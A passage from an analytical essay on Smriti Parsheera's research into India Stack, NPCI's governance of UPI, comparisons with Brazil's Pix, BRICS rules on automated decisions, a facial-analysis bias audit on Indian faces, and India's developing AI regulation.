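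Her main example is the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company owned by banks and payment firms that runs UPI. It writes the rules for the apps that use UPI and also has its own products, including RuPay cards. In 2011, a government advisory group foresaw that such bodies would tend to become monopolies and recommended competing ones. The Reserve Bank began a process to license competitors in 2019, but five years later it had not approved any. The Right to Information Act also does not cover the NPCI.

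The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan replied to her in a column titled *Alt Big Tech*. He accepts the need for rules on privacy and security but thinks she gives too much weight to private ownership. His reasons are that the Reserve Bank supervises the NPCI and has a seat on its board, and that the NPCI's ownership is too widely spread for any one shareholder to exploit it. He also thinks ordinary regulators lack the technical skill to run such systems, so India needs an intermediate body like the NPCI.

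His reply does not refute her main points. In the CASI article she writes that private ownership itself is not the problem. Having a central banker on the board does not give the public access to the NPCI's records or create a competitor. But most of her case is about what the NPCI could do, and she offers little evidence that it has misused data or kept a better product off the market. The NPCI has even tried to limit concentration among UPI apps by capping each one's share of payments at 30 per cent, though it has repeatedly postponed the cap, most recently in December 2024, to the end of 2026.

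### Inclusion and lower costs

Defenders of India Stack can point to a large increase in access to banking. The World Bank's Findex surveys found that 35 per cent of Indian adults had a financial account in 2011, 80 per cent in 2017 and 89 per cent in 2024. Aadhaar made it cheaper to check new customers, which matters most for accounts that will hold very little money. But the government also ran a campaign from 2014 to open basic accounts for poor households, so the technology was not the only cause of the increase. Having an account also doesn't mean using it digitally. In a Nielsen survey that Parsheera cites, men made up 69 per cent of users of online banking and digital payments.

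The claims about public savings are less well supported. In 2021 the head of the Aadhaar agency put the savings at 2.25 trillion rupees. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera had argued in 2018 that the government's numbers had no solid basis. One difficulty is that spending also falls when an eligible person is denied a benefit because an Aadhaar check failed.

Matthan and Shreya Ramann, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2022), defend a "technolegal" approach, in which technical systems supplement the law. DEPA supplements the law well when it records consent, but poorly once the data has reached the lender, where only a regulator can act.

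Parsheera could have drawn more support for her argument from the history of the individual systems. UPI and the account aggregators both had a regulator and rules before they launched. Parliament passed the payments law in 2007, and the Reserve Bank issued its account aggregator rules in 2016, five years before the launch. Aadhaar and Aarogya Setu started without a statute, and much of her evidence of coercion comes from them. Four systems are too few to prove that early rules help, and a payment app is easier to refuse than a welfare ID, but the pattern fits her argument. Early rules are not enough, however, since UPI still has the problems of monopoly and secrecy that she describes.

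### The "BRICS stack" and Pix

Parsheera's view of digital governance in the Global South comes through in her work on India rather than in a general theory. She thinks home-grown systems can serve development and reduce the dominance of foreign platforms, and the summary of her 2023 Interledger Foundation session calls the Indian and Brazilian work on payments a "highly successful approach". But she worries about what she calls a "technology first model of governance", in which legal safeguards come later or not at all. The problem is more serious when other countries adopt India's designs, because they may have no independent body to check how their own agencies use them. She therefore places some of the responsibility on the international organisations and donors that promote these systems.

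Belli and Magalhães (2024) are more hopeful in *Toward a BRICS Stack?*, their introduction to the journal issue in which Parsheera's paper appeared. Their "stack" is a way of analysing national policy in five layers (governance, funding, infrastructure, services and data), not a proposal for common software across the five countries. They argue that a country gains digital sovereignty by coordinating all five layers. They treat India Stack as a leading example but add that a stack does not guarantee transparency or accountability, and they acknowledge that Parsheera's account is "less rosy" than the usual one.

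The difference is therefore mainly one of emphasis, but Belli and Magalhães make a doubtful claim when they suggest that political stability may have been among the most important reasons for the progress of Russia, India and China, and that instability held back Brazil and South Africa. Brazil developed Pix, an instant payment system they describe as highly successful, between 2016 and 2020, a period that began with the impeachment of a president. Stability can also mean that a government faces fewer checks, and the article on Russia in the same issue links digital public services to growing surveillance.

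Pix is the best available comparison for UPI. It does much the same job and took some inspiration from UPI, but Brazil's central bank owns and runs it. Mila Samdub, another CyberBRICS researcher, is harsher about India than Parsheera. In *What Would it Take for Digital Public Infrastructures to Actually Serve the Public?*, Samdub argues that India Stack uses public resources for corporate profit, whereas Brazil builds its systems under strong public oversight and with civil society's participation.

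A publicly owned payment system can still become a gatekeeper. Brazil's central bank writes the rules for Pix, operates it and supervises the banks that use it, which puts more power in one institution than India's arrangement does. Interledger's *The promise and peril of DPI for competition policy*, the summary of a 2024 talk on Parsheera's theme, names both UPI and Pix before raising the risks of lock-in and market concentration. But Brazil's central bank has to answer requests under the country's freedom of information law, while the NPCI doesn't have to under India's. Brazil's data protection law also took effect in September 2020, two months before Pix opened to the public, whereas UPI has operated since 2016 without a comparable law in force.

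## Automated decisions, facial recognition and AI rules

Parsheera's 2025 chapter on the DPDP Act has about a page on artificial intelligence. The Act covers both wholly and partly automated processing, so a bank that scores loan applicants with software must meet the ordinary duties on consent, security and accuracy. But the Act gives people no additional right when software alone makes a decision about them. Parsheera writes that Brazil, South Africa and the European Union do.

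India also had no AI law. NITI Aayog had published a national strategy in 2018 and two papers on responsible AI in 2021, none of them binding. The IT ministry had issued advisories, including one in March 2024 that told companies to get government approval before deploying untested or unreliable models. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after industry and civil society objected. Parsheera thought such advisories were too sweeping and noted that they had no basis in legislation. She had made the same complaint about the rules for Aarogya Setu.

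A proposed Digital India Act might have filled the gap. In 2023 the government said the act would regulate high-risk AI and protect people against automated decisions. The proposal then stalled, and Parsheera concluded that the future of AI law in India was unclear.

### A refused pension in five countries

Suppose a government agency's software matches a widow to a car registered to someone else with the same name. It classifies her as too well off for her pension and stops the payments without any official looking at the case.

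Article 16 of Russia's personal data law forbids decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing, unless the person affected agrees in writing or a federal law permits them and protects that person's interests. The agency responsible must explain how it makes such decisions, let the person object and answer the objection within 30 days.

South Africa also bans automated decisions by default, in section 71 of its Protection of Personal Information Act, but its ban is narrower. It applies only when the software builds a profile of the person, covering for example her creditworthiness, health or conduct. The agency could argue that matching a name to a vehicle register is not profiling. The ban also does not apply where another law governs the decision and protects her interests, as pension legislation might.

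In China, article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets the widow demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her rights. She can also refuse such a decision if software alone made it. The law covers state bodies too, but Wang, Chang and Chen (2025) find in *Assessing the Chinese Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Beyond* that it restricts them much less than companies. She would therefore probably have more success against a lender than against a pension agency.

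Under article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law, a person can ask an agency to review an automated decision and disclose the criteria it used. If the agency refuses to disclose them on grounds of commercial secrecy, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. The law does not require a human to carry out the review. The original 2018 text did, but the government removed the requirement before the law took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore it. An agency that refused someone because of a wrong record could therefore run the same software on the same record and refuse them again.

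In India she would have to rely on more general duties. Because the agency is using the data to make a decision about her, section 8(3) of the DPDP Act requires the data to be accurate and complete. Once the main provisions take effect in May 2027, she can complain to the agency and then to the Data Protection Board. The Board could fine the agency, but the Act does not entitle her to an explanation or human review of the decision. Her rights to see and correct data also apply to data she agreed to share, so the agency could dispute them if it took the car record from another government database.

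She could still use the pension scheme's own appeal procedure, if it has one, or petition a High Court. Indian courts intervene in such cases. After the state of Telangana cancelled ration cards on the basis of computer checks, the Supreme Court ordered officials in 2022 to verify the cancellations in the field, though many of the households had by then been without their cards for years.

Parsheera is right about India but partly wrong about the other countries. She says Brazil gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it gives them only a right to have those decisions reviewed. China's law is closer to her description. She introduces Brazil and South Africa as examples, so leaving out China and Russia is not an error in itself. But she should have included them, because comparing all five countries would have strengthened her case. India is the only one whose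 data protection law has no specific rule on automated decisions.

### Testing facial processing on Indian faces

Parsheera's most direct work on AI is a 2021 experiment with Gaurav Jain that tested how well commercial software analyses Indian faces. Earlier audits had used mostly African, European and American faces. The best known of these, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that three commercial tools misclassified the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

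In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (2021), Jain and Parsheera used photographs that election candidates had filed with the Election Commission of India between May 2019 and November 2020. They began with 49,346 records and kept 32,184 after removing duplicates and faulty entries. The candidates came from every state and were aged 18 to 100, but only 3,524, about 11 per cent, were women. Fourteen had registered as third gender, a category that Indian law recognises.

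They ran the photographs through Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition, Face++ from China and FaceX from India. Each tool had to find the face, classify the person's gender and estimate their age. The researchers then compared the results with what the candidates had declared. They did not test facial recognition proper, which compares images to confirm who someone is or to pick them out of a database.

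Amazon's tool failed to find a face in only 0.05 per cent of the pictures. Microsoft's failed in 3.17 per cent, or just over a thousand people, and FaceX missed 865 people.

All four tools misclassified women more often than men. Face++ had the largest gap, with an error rate of 14.68 per cent for women and almost zero for men. The gap was 9.12 percentage points for FaceX and 2.14 for Amazon. The dataset had so few women that Face++'s overall error rate would have been less than 2 per cent, so a buyer who saw only that figure would have missed the problem. None of the tools could classify the third-gender candidates correctly, since they offered only "male" and "female".

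Age was harder still to estimate. Even when Jain and Parsheera accepted any result within ten years of the declared age, the tools were wrong in 14.3 to 42.2 per cent of cases. They tended to underestimate age, especially for older people. FaceX did worst, partly because it returns preset age ranges, so the researchers had to use the midpoint of each range as its estimate.

The paper compares its results for Face++ with a 2019 audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the tool misclassified only 2.5 per cent of women in a set of African and European parliamentarians, down from a much higher rate a year earlier. Jain and Parsheera suspect that the company had fixed the failure that researchers publicised without making the tool work well for everyone. That may be right, but the two sets of photographs also differed in other ways. Some of the Indian pictures were scans of printed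 photographs, for example, so the test can't show how much of the difference in error rates was due to the people photographed.

The dataset was much larger than earlier collections of Indian faces, but candidates are not representative of India's population. Jain and Parsheera did not measure skin tone, and they decided against inferring caste from surnames because the guesses would often be wrong. Most of the pictures were front-facing portraits with even lighting and a plain background, so errors would probably be more common with images from a street camera or a cheap phone.

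They argue that the errors matter because a person whose face the software cannot find may be unable to enter a building or collect a benefit. Manual alternatives often exist on paper, but experience with Aadhaar shows that they may not work in practice. They write that accuracy is necessary, but that a more accurate system can also encourage wider and more exploitative use.

### What later audits found

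The figures describe products as they were in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the functions that guess gender and age, so part of the audit covers features it has since retired.

Other studies suggest the general problem was real. *Two-Face* (2021), an audit from about the same time that included Indian faces, found that the tools classified gender with at least 90 per cent accuracy on clean images, but some did much worse on images the researchers had degraded. This supports the suspicion that tests on tidy portraits overstate how well the tools work in ordinary use.

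In 2024, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, by Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, reported a larger test using photographs of athletes from eight countries, more than half of them from the Global South. Accuracy in identifying gender ranged from 98.2 per cent for Microsoft's tool to 38.1 per cent for Face++, which again had a large gap between men and women. In one setting, retraining cut the difference between men and women from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Poor performance on particular groups therefore results at least partly from developers' choices about training and testing.

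Research has since moved on to vision-language models, which handle images and text together. *IndicFairFace* (2026) offers a balanced set of Indian faces for testing whether such models treat people from different regions differently, a question that Jain and Parsheera did not examine. It used automatic filters to discard cartoons and poor images, but one of these detects skin by its colour and could remove some of the faces that software handles badly.

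### Accuracy and legality

A police system that never makes a mistake could still be unlawful. Under the 2017 privacy judgment of India's Supreme Court, a state intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. Accuracy is relevant to proportionality, but even a perfectly accurate system needs a basis in law.

In 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the city's police to use facial recognition to look for missing children. According to Carnegie Endowment (2020), the police later used it to monitor peaceful protests, without any legal oversight of the change. Carnegie Endowment also argues that a Cabinet note officials had relied on for facial recognition is a procedural document and cannot serve as a legal basis. The police reported an accuracy of about 2 per cent in 2018, and the software sometimes matched missing boys to pictures of girls. The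 police would need legal authority to scan protests even if the software were accurate.

The DPDP Act does not provide that authority. It regulates how organisations handle data, and the government can exempt security agencies from it entirely. It also does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves or that another law requires someone to publish (section 3). That exclusion covers election candidates' photographs. It makes an audit like Jain and Parsheera's easier, but it would also allow a company to train a facial recognition system on the same pictures without asking anyone. The two researchers kept their cleaned dataset private partly to prevent such uses.

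### India's slow move towards an AI law

India's AI policy has changed since Parsheera finished her chapter, although most of it is still voluntary. The IT ministry released its AI governance guidelines in November 2025, based on seven principles, or "sutras", including "innovation over restraint". The guidelines also recommend a governance group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute, according to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). A month after the release, the government still said that its February 2026 AI summit would produce recommendations rather than immediate binding rules, according to Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India’s growing role in global AI discussions* (2025). The government has since set up an AI Governance and Economic Group, which Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) sees as a sign that it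 prefers to coordinate AI policy centrally.

The final data protection rules contain one binding duty on algorithms, rule 13(3), which Parsheera had noted in the draft as rule 12(3). It requires "significant" data fiduciaries, which the government designates, to check that their technical measures, including algorithmic software, are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rule will not apply until May 2027. It lists activities such as hosting, displaying, storing and sharing data, but not making decisions. Since the Act also contains no right against automated decisions, it is hard to see how a company would breach the rule merely by leaving a decision to software.

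Rules on deepfakes have developed faster. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. These rules are binding, but they govern what platforms publish, so they would not help the widow.

In July 2026 the government changed its position on legislation. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, said the time had probably come for a separate AI law (The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026)). In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month to lay the foundation for a "techno-legal" framework (Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026)). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan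 Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

Parsheera wrote that India's policy papers did not point towards a regulatory framework. That was fair at the time, but the government has since said it wants one. Her broader judgement that the future of AI law in India is unclear still holds. Her criticism of India's "tech-first approach" is also a reason to be cautious about the word "techno-legal", because software can log an automated decision but only a legal duty can oblige an agency to reconsider it.

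The treatment of government agencies will matter as much as the rules for companies. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that an Indian AI law should follow the EU in imposing stricter duties on riskier systems, and should hold the state to the same standard as business. Parsheera's criticism of the DPDP Act's exemptions also supports holding the state to that standard. Her CyberBRICS writing covers systems that Indian agencies and companies already use and who is accountable for them. She takes no position there on the risks of the advanced models that the ministry cited.

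### AI rules elsewhere in BRICS

China has gone furthest in regulating AI. Since 2022 it has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, and it later added rules on synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. India attempted something similar in 2024 through an advisory, since withdrawn, that had no published regulation behind it.

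China also regulates facial recognition directly. Since June 2025, organisations that use it to verify identity have had to offer another method to people who refuse it. An Indian equivalent would address the exclusion that Jain and Parsheera describe. But these rules restrain companies more than the state, and Wang and colleagues point out that Chinese authorities can still justify facial recognition on public security grounds.

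Brazil's proposed AI law would do the most for people whose public assistance depends on a decision made by software. The bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, classifies such software as high-risk. People affected by high-risk systems could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human review. For these cases, the bill would restore much of what the 2019 veto removed from the data protection law. The Chamber of Deputies took up the bill in 2025, when Russia and South Africa were still relying mainly on strategies and policy documents. India also had no general AI statute, but it was unusual within BRICS in having no rule on automated decisions either.

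The BRICS governments have also made joint statements on AI, none of them binding. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance, in which they gave the United Nations the central role and defended each country's right to regulate AI in its own way. Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that their New Delhi Declaration of September 2026 describes AI as an immense opportunity for growth and sustainable development. These statements leave each government free to decide whether someone refused a benefit by software can have a person review the case.
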